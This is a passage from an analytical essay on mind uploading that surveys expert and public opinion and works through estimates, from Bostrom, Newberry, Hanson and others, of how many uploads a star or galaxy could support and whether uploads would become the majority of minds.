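Customers and supporters are keen too, though somewhat less so. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* covers people interested in cryonics (biostasis by cooling to very low temperatures). Of these, 43% said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years from now, after destructive uploading, as about themselves today. The survey's author found this baffling, and wondered whether they would accept a 1% chance of dying today as readily as a 1% chance of the simulated person dying in 200 years. Many people neglect their own health twenty years ahead, so the answer is probably better evidence that these respondents identify with the upload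 than of how much risk they would accept for its sake.

### What neuroscientists think a dead brain retains

Uploading a person from a preserved brain would work only if the brain still contains their memories after its activity stops. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* describes a survey led by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston. The 312 neuroscientists surveyed, some of them memory experts, largely agreed that memories have a lasting physical basis and don't depend on activity that ends when the brain is preserved.

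According to *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, 70.5% of respondents agreed that connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses are the main basis of long-term memory. Respondents had no clear consensus on which features, or what scale of detail, are critical. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could in theory create a whole brain emulation from a preserved brain.

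This uncertainty is consistent with the experiments on flies and worms, which left open how much detail would be needed to capture a human memory. Specialists did not differ significantly from their colleagues in their views on whether memories could be extracted from brain structure alone.

McKenzie and colleagues put a very similar statement about memory to the biostasis practitioners, and 17 of 21 (81%) agreed. At the neuroscientists' rate, 15 would have agreed, so the two groups hardly differ. Their estimates of feasibility, 62% for the practitioners and 40% for the neuroscientists, are hard to compare because the questions were different. The practitioners were asked whether emulation could ever revive anyone already preserved, so a single success would be enough. Their figure is also a mean, while the neuroscientists' is a median.

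The two surveys are also not independent. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* names McKenzie and Emil Kendziorra, the chief executive of a biostasis company, as co-organisers of the neuroscientists' survey. Gizmodo notes that Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book on why we should abolish death. This doesn't mean the organisers influenced the answers, and most neuroscientists have no stake in preservation. But neuroscientists who found the idea silly may have been less likely to reply, which would make the 40% figure too high.

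Of these figures, the neuroscientists' estimate is the most relevant to whether uploading is feasible, because neuroscientists study what an emulation would have to copy. It is not evidence about whether the emulation would feel anything.

### Forecasts about digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, professional forecasters and academics such as philosophers and cognitive scientists. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. This definition excludes uploads that feel nothing and conscious machines whose capacity for welfare is far below a human's.

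The median participant put the probability that such minds are possible in principle at 90%. The median probabilities that somebody would have created one were:

| By the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The participants considered brain simulations the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be AI systems based on machine learning. A brain simulation would copy something we already know to be conscious, but nobody can yet build a complete one, whereas companies release new AI systems every few weeks.

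The dates therefore can't be read as forecasts for uploads. A participant who gave a 50% chance of digital minds by 2050 might have attributed nearly all of that chance to machine learning. The same applies to the survey's most dramatic forecast, that within five years of the first digital mind, the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds could equal that of a billion humans. For that question, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and companies can copy such systems without scanning anyone.

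If a meteorologist keeps giving a 20% chance of rain, we can check the forecasts by counting the wet days. But nobody can say whether the event given a 4.5% probability took place, even though 2025 is over. Caviola and Saad also had participants predict one another's answers, which measures accuracy of a sort, but someone who is good at guessing colleagues' opinions might not be able to recognise a conscious computer.

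Caviola and Saad report that Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the American public when AI systems might develop subjective experience. The median respondent in each group gave 2050 as the year by which the chance reached 50%, the same year as in the survey of experts. This could be a real consensus, or people with little to go on could be choosing a round number that is comfortably far away. The researchers presumably knew much more than the public about how the systems work, yet gave the same answer, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

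### What the public approves of

Psychologists have studied public opinion of uploading mainly by asking whether people find it morally acceptable. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues did so in four studies with 952 participants in total. According to Kaj_Sotala's *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (2018), people who valued purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters were more inclined to condemn uploading. People who were anxious about death or condemned suicide were more accepting of it.

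Participants who condemned suicide were friendlier to uploading than average. If they had seen uploading as suicide, as Schneider does, they should have been the most hostile to it. The result suggests that many of them saw it as a way of staying alive. If so, their intuitions were closer to those of biostasis practitioners than to those of most philosophers. But this is an inference, because the studies measured approval, not beliefs about survival.

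People who are familiar with science fiction also tend to approve more of mind uploading. Religious people approved less in an American sample but not in a Finnish one, so the effect of religion may depend on the culture. In a later survey of 1,007 people, approval was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered. Someone who already expects to survive death has less use for a technology that promises survival. These are all statistical associations, and they don't establish that reading science fiction, for example, changes anyone's mind.

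People who disapprove of uploading might still think that uploads matter, just as people who find human cloning repugnant might still insist that any existing clone be treated decently. Caviola and Saad cite surveys by Anthis and colleagues, and by Dreksler and colleagues, as signs that some of the public shares researchers' concern about digital minds.

Their own participants expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare. Within a decade of the first digital mind, they expected moderate support for protecting such minds from harm but only limited support for full civil rights. Here too they assumed that machine learning would produce the first digital minds. Uploads might get more public support, since an upload of Ruth would have a name people knew and a family that might speak up for it. They might also get less, if voters had already decided that machines that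 talk about their feelings don't have any.

### Where the groups clash

Disagreement is widest over whether a person would survive uploading. Only 27.5% of philosophers think so. McKenzie and colleagues report that about half of the cryonics supporters felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter, as did 73% of the practitioners. Belief in survival rises with personal commitment to preservation. Some of these people may have persuaded themselves, but selection alone could produce the same pattern, because someone who believes an upload would be a stranger has one less reason to pay to preserve a brain.

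Because practitioners are self-selected, the number of them who believe in survival adds almost nothing to the arguments themselves. This doesn't show that they are mistaken, since a good argument for survival would also draw people into the field. Philosophers also choose their specialties. In the 2020 survey, decision theorists were a little more likely than others to choose survival, and specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy were a little less likely, though neither group had evidence that the other lacked.

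The gap between the two surveys on conscious machines is smaller than it looks. The 39% is the share of philosophers who expected some future AI to be conscious, while the 90% in the forecasting survey is a probability. A philosopher who thought conscious AI was 60% likely would presumably be counted in the 39%. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are plausible or important, because they recruited partly through groups that study them. More philosophers accepted conscious AI than rejected it, so the two groups lean the same way, though with very different degrees of confidence.

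If uploading ever begins, opinion polls will become even harder to interpret. One practitioner told McKenzie and colleagues that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of somebody with philosophical doubts would be unhappy to learn what it was running on. Suppose a clinic offered uploading to 1,000 philosophers who divided as the 2020 sample did, and only those who expected to survive accepted. A poll of the roughly 275 uploads would find nearly all of them sure that they had survived, although nobody had learned anything new. The 725 who remained biological would mostly think that the uploads had not survived, or be unsure. If the uploads then copied themselves, a poll of the whole population could soon find a majority who believed that people survive uploading.

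## How many uploads a galaxy could hold

How large a majority of uploads could grow depends on how many calculations an upload needs and how many a civilisation's computers can do. Bostrom estimated both in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that delays in settling space cost an enormous number of possible lives. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the vast group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain 10^13 stars. He assumed that computers powered by each star could do 10^42 operations (elementary calculations) per second, and that running one human brain would take 10^17. The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

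10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

For a more cautious figure, Bostrom supposed that ten billion (10^10) biological humans could live around an average star, or 10^23 in the supercluster. Uploads could outnumber them by 10^15 to one.

The figures for a single galaxy follow from Bostrom's assumptions, though he did not work them out. A galaxy of 10^11 stars could hold 10^36 uploads or 10^21 biological humans. The computers around just one star could run 10^25 uploads, 10,000 times the number of biological humans in the whole galaxy. Even if no other star had computers, uploads would make up 99.99% of the galaxy's population.

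The number of stars doesn't affect the ratio, because it multiplies both populations. The margin is 10^15, so Bostrom could be wrong by a factor of a million about any other input without changing which population is larger. But his figures for the brain and for biological humans could each be wrong by more than that.

### Every star within reach

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extended the calculation to all the stars that spacecraft from Earth could ever reach, and counted every life that could ever be lived instead of the population at one moment. *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to one chapter of the book, gives the total as at least 10^85 operations, enough for 10^58 emulated lives. That allows 10^27 operations per life, or very roughly a century at 10^18 operations per second.

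His figure for biological humans was 10^35 lives. The total comes to that if a tenth of 10^20 stars have a habitable planet and each planet supports a billion people for a billion years.

The ratio between the two figures is 10^23, even larger than in 2003, mostly because Bostrom assumed faster computers and a sparser biological population. If 10^20 stars each shine for 10^18 seconds (about 30 billion years), 10^85 operations is 10^47 per second for each star, which is 100,000 times his earlier figure. He also assumed fewer biological humans than before, with a billion around one star in ten, though he noted that rotating space habitats could raise their numbers by many orders of magnitude.

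### What one brain needs

Bostrom based his 10^17 on a count of synapses. If 10^11 neurons have 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carries 100 signals a second of 5 bits each, the brain handles about 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second. Moravec had estimated only 10^14 operations per second, by working out how much computing it takes to do what a well-understood piece of the retina does and scaling up to the whole brain.

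Both methods ignore most of what happens inside a neuron. Bostrom accepted that an emulation might have to model the inner workings of synapses and of the branches that receive their signals. He also expected that some of the brain's work could be done with less computation, because the brain probably uses many unreliable parts to do what a few reliable ones could do. The experiments on flies support both points, since simple model neurons were enough to predict feeding but not the effects of drifting chemicals.

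In a report that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving used four methods to estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks. An upload might need far more computing power than that, because a computer could match a person at chess and arithmetic without having any of that person's memories.

The computing power an emulation needs depends heavily on what Zanichelli and colleagues call the "chosen level of biophysical detail". For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the calculations needed per second by multiplying the number of things to model by the calculations each one needs per time step and the number of steps per second. To model electrical activity within neurons, for example, they divided the brain into 10^15 compartments and allowed 1,000 calculations per compartment at each of 10,000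 steps a second, for a total of 10^22 calculations per second.

The first two columns of this table follow their estimates. The third divides Bostrom's 10^42 by the second.

| What the software models | Operations per second for one brain | Uploads one star could run |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 10^27 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 10^24 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 10^20 |
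| The chemicals of metabolism as well | 10^25 | 10^17 |
| The states and positions of groups of proteins | 10^30 | 10^12 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | None at normal speed |

According to AI Impacts (2015), the participants in the roadmap workshop thought the most plausible levels were those that need 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25. (The inputs listed for spiking neurons actually multiply to 10^19, so the first of these may be ten times too low.)

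A virtual world would add little to the computing power required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of what even the simplest of the three favoured models requires.

If each star supports ten billion biological humans, uploads could outnumber them unless emulating a brain takes more than 10^32 operations per second. Every level in the table except the last needs far less. An emulation that included the brain's metabolism would need 100 million times as much computing as Bostrom assumed, and there could still be ten million uploads for every biological human. His conclusion therefore holds even if he greatly underestimated the computing a brain needs, as long as ten billion is a fair estimate of a star's biological population.

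### Ten billion people around a star

Ten billion is roughly the population of one crowded planet. If the computers may use a star's energy on a vast scale, biological humans should be allowed to do the same. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10^26 watts. Shared among ten billion people, that is 4 × 10^16 watts each, about a fifth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, allows for a far larger biological population. He takes 11 billion as a cautious estimate of how many people the Earth can support, then multiplies it by two billion because the Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. This gives 2 × 10^19 people in the Solar System. For digital minds, he assumes that computers turn energy into thought about as efficiently as a brain, which uses 20 watts. On that assumption, 1% of the Sun's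 output could run about 10^23 digital minds.

On these figures, digital minds outnumber biological humans by about 5,000 to one in the Solar System. For the galaxy, Newberry gives 10^34 digital minds and 10^25 biological humans, a ratio of a billion to one. The ratio should be the same as for the Solar System, because he multiplies both populations by the number of stars. The biological figure looks like a slip, since 2 × 10^19 people around each of 10^11 stars makes 2 × 10^30. The slip also lowers his biological figure for the reachable universe, where he gives 10^35 biological humans and 10^44 digital minds.

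Even with 2 × 10^19 people around one star, each person would have about 19 megawatts, which is ample. On Earth, most sunlight warms oceans and deserts rather than growing food. Suppose that people lived in space habitats, which could catch nearly all of the Sun's light, and used 10 kilowatts each. That figure is an assumption, but a modest one. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy, so if crops turned 1% of the light they received into food, growing enough for one person would take the full 10 kilowatts. The Sun could then support about 4 × 10^22 biological humans, or four trillion times Bostrom's figure.

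Dividing his 10^42 operations per second among that many people gives 2.5 × 10^19 each, so uploads would be more numerous only if each needed less than that. At Bostrom's 10^17, a star could still support 250 uploads for every biological human. At 10^22, enough to model the electrical activity within neurons, biological humans would outnumber uploads by 400 to one, and at 10^25 by 400,000 to one. Biological humans would therefore be more numerous at two of the three levels that the workshop thought most plausible.

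Building materials could run out before sunlight does. The bodies of 4 × 10^22 people weighing 70 kilograms each would have nearly half the mass of the Earth. If each person also needed ten tonnes of habitat, the habitats would take about 67 Earth masses of material, and the four rocky planets together have only about two. That is enough for roughly 10^21 people, which raises the break-even point to about 10^21 operations per second. This limit is not firm, because the builders might find more material in the giant planets or the Sun.

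### The same starlight for both

The comparison is still unfair if it allots biological humans a star's whole output but limits computers to 10^42 operations per second. Bostrom took that number from Robert Bradbury's rough estimate for a computer with the mass of a large planet, not from the most computation a star's energy could power.

Physics does set a minimum energy for ordinary computing. By Landauer's principle, as *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) explains, erasing one bit of information takes at least

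kT ln 2

joules, where T is the computer's temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 290 kelvins, a mild 17 °C, this comes to about 2.8 × 10^−21 joules.

A Dyson sphere is a structure that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) calculates that a 90% efficient Dyson sphere around the Sun, at about 290 kelvins, could erase at most 10^47 bits per second.

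One operation in a brain emulation might multiply two long numbers, erasing many bits. The number of erasures depends on the hardware. If it is 1,000, the Sun could power 10^44 operations per second. Bostrom's figure of 10^42 would correspond to about 100,000 erasures per operation. His estimate of 10^58 lives depends on 10^47 operations per second per star, which in effect allows one erasure per operation. At 1,000 erasures per operation, the estimate falls to 10^55 lives.

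Once both populations have the same star, its size no longer matters. The comparison depends only on how many watts each kind of person needs. If an upload needs c operations per second and each operation erases b bits, then

uploads per biological human = 10,000 / (c × b × 2.8 × 10^−21)

This table assumes 1,000 erasures per operation and computers that work at the physical minimum, at 290 kelvins.

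| Operations per second for one brain | Power for one upload | Which is more numerous on the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.3 watts | Uploads, by about 36,000 to one |
| 10^18 | 3 watts | Uploads, by about 3,600 to one |
| 10^22 | 28 kilowatts | Biological humans, by about 3 to one |
| 10^25 | 28 megawatts | Biological humans, by about 2,800 to one |

The break-even point is about 3.6 × 10^21 operations per second. At ten erasures per operation, that point would be a hundred times higher, and the third row would also favour uploads.

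Real computers are far from this minimum. If speed rose in proportion to hardware, running the Fudan simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons at normal speed would take about 1.7 million graphics processors, 120 times the 14,000 it used. At an assumed 300 watts each, they would use about 500 megawatts, enough for 50,000 biological humans at 10 kilowatts each. With hardware like that, biological humans would outnumber uploads even if the crudest emulation were good enough.

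Newberry's 20 watts per digital mind is a reasonable middle estimate, because human brains run on about that much. At that rate, the 10 kilowatts used by one biological human could support 500 digital minds. Even if biological humans needed only the 100 watts in their food, the same power could support five digital minds per human, because most of a body's energy goes to parts other than the brain. But an emulation may have to calculate what a brain's molecules will do next, which the brain itself doesn't have to do. If each operation takes 1,000 erasures at the minimum energy, 20 watts supports about 7 × 10^18 operations per second. That is enough to emulate spiking neurons but far too little to emulate the electrical activity within them.

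Colder computers could do more with the same energy, since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) estimates that very large, cold spheres around the Sun could reach 10^49 logical operations per second. But the heat a surface gives off falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so a computer a hundred times colder would need about 100 million times the surface area to shed the same heat. This helps explain why *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) generally recommends very small, hot spheres instead when mass is the scarce resource.

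The 2023 paper also finds little or no computing advantage in a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells in which each shell runs on waste heat from the one inside it. Bradbury, who supplied the 10^42 figure, also proposed this design. The finding does not weaken Bostrom's estimate, because a single shell could exceed 10^42 if each operation erased fewer than about 100,000 bits.

Engineers might also get below Landauer's minimum, because it applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer can do any calculation reversibly, by keeping enough information at each step to run that step backwards. The minimum would not apply to such a computer, so even a very detailed emulation might need less power than a biological human. Biological humans have no comparable way to live without food, which favours uploads in the very long run. However, nobody has built a reversible computer on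 anything like the scale of a brain emulation.

### Faster minds and slower ones

The number of uploads a star can power also depends on how fast they run. Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. An upload that ran 1,000 times faster than a brain would experience 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year.

Running an upload at 1,000 times normal speed saves no computing, because each subjective second still takes the same calculations. On Bostrom's figures, the upload would need 10^20 operations per calendar second instead of 10^17, and so about 1,000 times as much hardware and power. A star that could power 10^25 uploads at normal speed could power only 10^22 at the faster speed. Either way, the uploads would live through a total of 10^25 subjective years in each calendar year.

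The star could run more uploads if each ran more slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, it could run 10^28 uploads, though each would experience less than nine hours a year. Memory might keep the number below that, because a slow upload needs as much storage as a fast one. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of spiking neurons would need about 8,000 terabytes per brain.

A civilisation could therefore multiply its number of uploads by a thousand by slowing them all down, without adding any experience. A better way to compare uploads with biological humans is to count the subjective years they live per calendar year. When uploads run at normal human speed, the ratios are the same as in a headcount, so the comparisons above don't change.

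Running faster would also make the galaxy feel larger to uploads. A radio message takes over four years to reach the nearest star, so an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would wait more than 8,000 subjective years for a reply. A message across the whole galaxy would take about 100 million subjective years to arrive.

### The share needed for a majority

These figures are all capacities, meaning the number of minds a star or galaxy could support if somebody devoted its energy to them. Estimating a population also requires knowing how much of that energy each group would get.

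Suppose the energy that supports one biological human can run R uploads. Uploads are then the majority if they use more than 1/(1 + R) of the energy. With Bostrom's original ratio of 10^15, one part in a million billion would be enough. If each upload needs 10^18 operations per second, with 1,000 erasures per operation, and each biological human uses 10 kilowatts, uploads would need about 0.03% of the energy. At 10^22 operations per second, they would need about 74%.

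If coarse emulations are good enough and computers come close to the physical minimum for energy use, uploads could be the majority while using a tiny part of the galaxy's energy. If an upload has to include the electrical detail of every neuron, uploads might need most of that energy to be the majority. The comparison therefore depends more on how much neural detail a mind needs than on the number of stars.

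Even an enormous capacity does not guarantee that uploads would be the majority. Newberry describes a very sceptical reader who accepts that digital lives use resources a billion times more efficiently than biological ones, but expects them to get only a trillionth of humanity's resources. That would leave one digital person for every thousand biological humans.

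## Whether uploads would in fact become the majority

Even if a galaxy had room for 10^36 uploads, it could contain none, because somebody would have to want each one and pay to run it. People who expect most minds to be uploads usually begin their argument with how easy it is to copy software.

### Twenty-three doublings

Hanson argued in 1994 that only the supply of hardware and money would limit the number of copies, because copies need no upbringing or training. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) add in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that their population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

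Suppose that there are 1,000 uploads and that the number doubles every year. After n years there are

1,000 × 2^n

uploads. This passes eight billion, roughly the present human population, when 2^n reaches eight million, which takes about 23 years. Biological humans could hardly delay this by having more children. If their numbers grew by 2% a year, about as fast as they ever have, uploads would overtake them only eight months later.

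The starting number doesn't matter much either, since starting with one upload instead of 1,000 adds only ten years. The doubling time matters far more. If each doubling took ten years, uploads would need 230 years to pass eight billion.

Each doubling also needs twice as many computers and twice as much power. If an upload ran on 20 watts, as a brain does, eight billion of them would use 160 gigawatts, about a twentieth of the electricity the world now generates. If each needed 28 kilowatts, the earlier estimate for emulating the electrical activity within neurons, they would use more than ten times as much energy as humanity now gets from all sources. On that assumption, growth on Earth could stall long before uploads caught up with humans in number. Chip production is another bottleneck. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Saad notes that one company in Taiwan makes most of the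 advanced chips, though he knows of no fundamental barrier to making vastly more.

Uploads might become the majority of all the people who had ever lived before they were the majority of people alive. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners would face pressure to delete obsolete digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. A computer that ran a new mind every week would host 52 lives a year. But Shulman and Bostrom aren't sure that an exact copy of an existing mind would be a new person.

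### One willing lawyer

Even if copying is easy, someone would have to pay for eight billion uploads, and Hanson's explanation is that they would be cheap workers. In his 1994 article, he imagines an upload who practises contract law and is indifferent to whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start without her savings or her spouse. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. If nobody will give the copy its hardware, it can borrow the price and repay the loan from its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy.

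Suppose, as an invented example, that lawyers earn $100,000 a year. Running an upload costs $8,000, the loan repayments are $2,000, and the lawyer wants each copy to have $2,000 left over. She will keep making copies until the wage falls to $12,000. If clients buy twice as much legal work whenever the price halves, a profession of one million lawyers will grow to about 8.3 million. Few biological lawyers could live on $12,000, so nearly all of the 8.3 million would be copies of her.

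The argument requires only one willing upload in each trade. If no upload knows a trade, a lender can pay for a copy to learn it. Hanson expects the change to be slower in some jobs, because early uploads would lack good bodies and a workforce of near-identical copies might be short of new ideas.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) extends the model to a whole society of emulations, or "ems", which displace humans in most jobs, perhaps within a century. The model assumes that people can copy brains cheaply before they can write software as capable as a human, that owners compete freely, and that no government stops the copying. It allows wages to rise at first. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise while machines mostly help human workers, then fall once machines have taken over enough jobs.

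The economist Bryan Caplan attacked the book in a review for Econlib (2016). He was most scornful of Hanson's claim that the em economy would double about once a month. Hanson argues partly from 3D printers, which can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Caplan replied that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning laws, scarce minerals and any crucial task that ems do badly. He would be amazed if ems doubled the present rate of growth.

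Caplan is right that a printer is poor evidence about an economy, which also needs ore, sites and permits. But the disagreement affects when uploads would become the majority more than whether they would. If uploads doubled every month, 1,000 of them would pass eight billion in under two years. If their number grew at 6% a year, about double the world economy's usual rate, they would take around 270 years.

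Caplan also asked why employers wouldn't copy only the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. Under Hanson's own model they might, since the people willing to accept the lowest wages would have the most copies. An upload majority could therefore number in the billions but come from only a few hundred scans, possibly not including Ruth's.

Readers of the review raised doubts about demand. One asked what the ems would produce and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to survive, which for ems means computers, energy and cooling. Another suggested switching on an emulated chef, asking for a recipe and switching the chef off. Hanson replied that many workers become more useful as they learn about their customers, tools and suppliers. He is probably right about workers such as lawyers, but in jobs where the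 reader's suggestion works, there would be many brief lives and few uploads running at any one time.

### Thirty grams

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how a civilisation could spread from one star to other galaxies. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space, where other machines turn half the rock into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. Allowing five years to process each batch of rock, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors would then form a swarm around the Sun, a loose kind of Dyson sphere.

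The swarm would power giant electromagnetic guns that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and whatever else it needs. Most of the probe's mass is the rocket that slows it down on arrival. The table gives the launch times if all the swarm's power went to the launches. The last column is for a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980.

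| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

On the same figures, launching two fission probes to each of the 250 billion stars in our galaxy would take about six weeks. Armstrong and Sandberg expect journeys inside the galaxy to be slower and so use less energy. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would still cross the galaxy in about a million years.

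Nobody has built anything like a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg think one is possible because an acorn weighs a gram and can build an oak tree. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If space held ten times as much large dust, reaching distant galaxies would become problematic.

Digital minds have a large advantage on such journeys because they weigh almost nothing. A ship with human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. A fission probe has more than a million times the mass of the replicator it carries. At the same ratio, a 5,000-tonne ship would need a launch mass of about six billion tonnes to stop from half the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond, with two types of carbon atom as bits, could store the population of Britain at 100 terabytes per brain.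 At the 8,000 terabytes per brain that Sandberg and Bostrom allow for a model of spiking neurons, it could still store about 780,000 people.

But biological humans could travel as data too. A human genome takes up far less memory than an uploaded brain, and a replicator that can build a factory might also be able to build an artificial womb. Machines would then have to raise the first generation of children, whereas uploads would arrive as trained adults who already knew one another.

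Uploads wouldn't need a ship once there were receivers at the far end. Hanson suggested in 1994 that they could travel over ordinary communication lines. An 8,000-terabyte mind sent at a trillion bits per second would take about 18 hours to transmit and a little over four years to reach the nearest star. Hanson warned that pirates might intercept a traveller and enslave the copies. He also thought that fast uploads would find space colonisation more daunting than we do, because the galaxy would feel larger to them. An upload could switch itself off for the trip, but its fast friends at home would have aged thousands of years by the time it arrived.

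Armstrong and Sandberg's replicators need some artificial intelligence on board, but they don't need to carry anybody. A civilisation might send them as "police probes" to stop rivals or runaways from settling, and leave the stars unused. Saad argues that if human values keep some control over the future, minds will live on the new worlds, and that most of those minds will be digital because space is hard on living bodies. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect the digital minds to be uploads.

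### Digital minds that nobody scanned

Anything that runs on a computer has the advantages of copying, low running costs and easy travel. These advantages support the claim that most minds will be digital, which people often confuse with the claim that most minds will be uploads. Bostrom's 2002 passage about uploads opens with the condition "Suppose uploads come before human-level artificial intelligence", and Hanson's 1994 article has the same condition in its title.

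One reason Hanson expected uploads to arrive before human-level artificial intelligence was that AI research seemed to be progressing slowly. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in artificial intelligence how far their field had come in that time. They typically told him 5 to 10% of the way to human-level abilities, which would mean another two to four centuries at the same pace.

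AI systems now write working software and prove mathematical theorems, while no one has emulated the brain of a mouse. Saad cites an estimate that the computing used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. When he wrote, the largest training run had used 3.5 × 10^26 operations, roughly as much computing as a human brain does in 10,000 years. AI could still stall before it matches humans at everything, but uploading would have to advance enormously to arrive first.

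Even if uploads came first, they might not keep their lead, because minds designed from scratch could need far fewer resources. Saad's comparison implies that matching a brain's abilities takes about 10^15 operations per second. The roadmap workshop thought 10^18 to 10^25 most plausible for an emulation, which has to reproduce every neuron whether or not it helps with the job. An emulated accountant would run billions of simulated neurons to add up a column of figures, which a pocket calculator can do with a few thousand transistors. An upload would also want friends, rest and a sense of purpose, whereas Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could design minds whose wants are trivially easy to satisfy.

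In Hanson's model, wages fall to the cost of the cheapest adequate worker. If an upload costs $10,000 a year to run and a designed mind that does the same work costs $10, employers will stop hiring uploads for the same reason they stopped hiring biological humans. Uploads could then survive only on savings, on charity, or in jobs where somebody insisted on a human.

Uploads might also help bring about their own replacement. Another reader of the Econlib review argued that people who could emulate brains would have endless subjects to experiment on, and would soon learn to change them. Bostrom suggested "streamlining" an upload's architecture to make it cleverer. After enough streamlining, the program would no longer emulate anyone's brain, so it would no longer be an upload by his definition.

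Designed systems count towards a majority only if they are minds. Saad gives about a 70% chance that an AI system could matter morally for its own sake at all. If consciousness requires something close to a brain's organisation but can run on ordinary computers, a faithful upload would be conscious, while a program with a very different design might not be. Uploads could then be the majority of conscious beings even if they did only a tiny share of the work.

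### Reasons to copy people anyway

Employers and voters might trust uploads more than designed minds. Ruth's upload would have her forty-year record as a teacher, and people know roughly what humans want and how they go wrong. A designed mind might have aims that nobody had noticed. But Ruth's record is a guide only to the upload as it was when it was first made, and an owner could later alter its values without changing its manners. Hanson pointed out that uploads might control their faces more directly than we do, which would make their lies harder to spot.

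People might also prefer uploads because they regard them as family. Hanson calls uploads our descendants, but Caplan objected that he and almost everyone else see the biological humans as their descendants. Neither view seems likely to persuade everyone, but many people would probably leave money to an uploaded husband or daughter that they would never leave to a software company's program.

Others would upload themselves, especially if they were dying and expected to survive the process. These uploads couldn't form a lasting majority without copying themselves. If all eight billion people alive today became uploads and never copied themselves, 1,000 designed minds that doubled every year would outnumber them in 23 years.

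Control over computers would matter more than the number of volunteers. If the computing needed for one upload can run 1,000 designed minds, uploads will be the majority of digital minds only if they get more than about 99.9% of the computing. This is possible, because Hanson expects biological humans to own nearly everything when the em era begins, and they and their uploads might agree to reserve computers for minds of human origin. But they would have to keep turning down a great deal of cheap labour.

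### Competition and consciousness

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described two ways in which competition could destroy most of what we value in a population of uploads. In the first, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better. An upload might start by buying a module for arithmetic and later buy one for judging contracts. The most profitable combination of modules might eventually contain nothing conscious. In the second, uploads stay conscious but give up everything that isn't economically useful. Humour, art and dancing may have evolved partly because they showed mates and allies that someone had a healthy mind. An upload that could prove its abilities more efficiently might have no use for them, and uploads that kept spending time on them would be outcompeted.

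A slightly slower rate of copying would be enough to make one kind of upload a small minority. A population of 1,000 uploads would have to double 73 times to reach 10^25, the number that one star's computers could run on Bostrom's capacity figures. Suppose that uploads who only work and uploads who also dance start in equal numbers, and that the dancers double nine times for every ten times the workers do. After the workers have doubled 73 times, the dancers will have doubled about 66 times, and the workers will outnumber them by about 150 to one.

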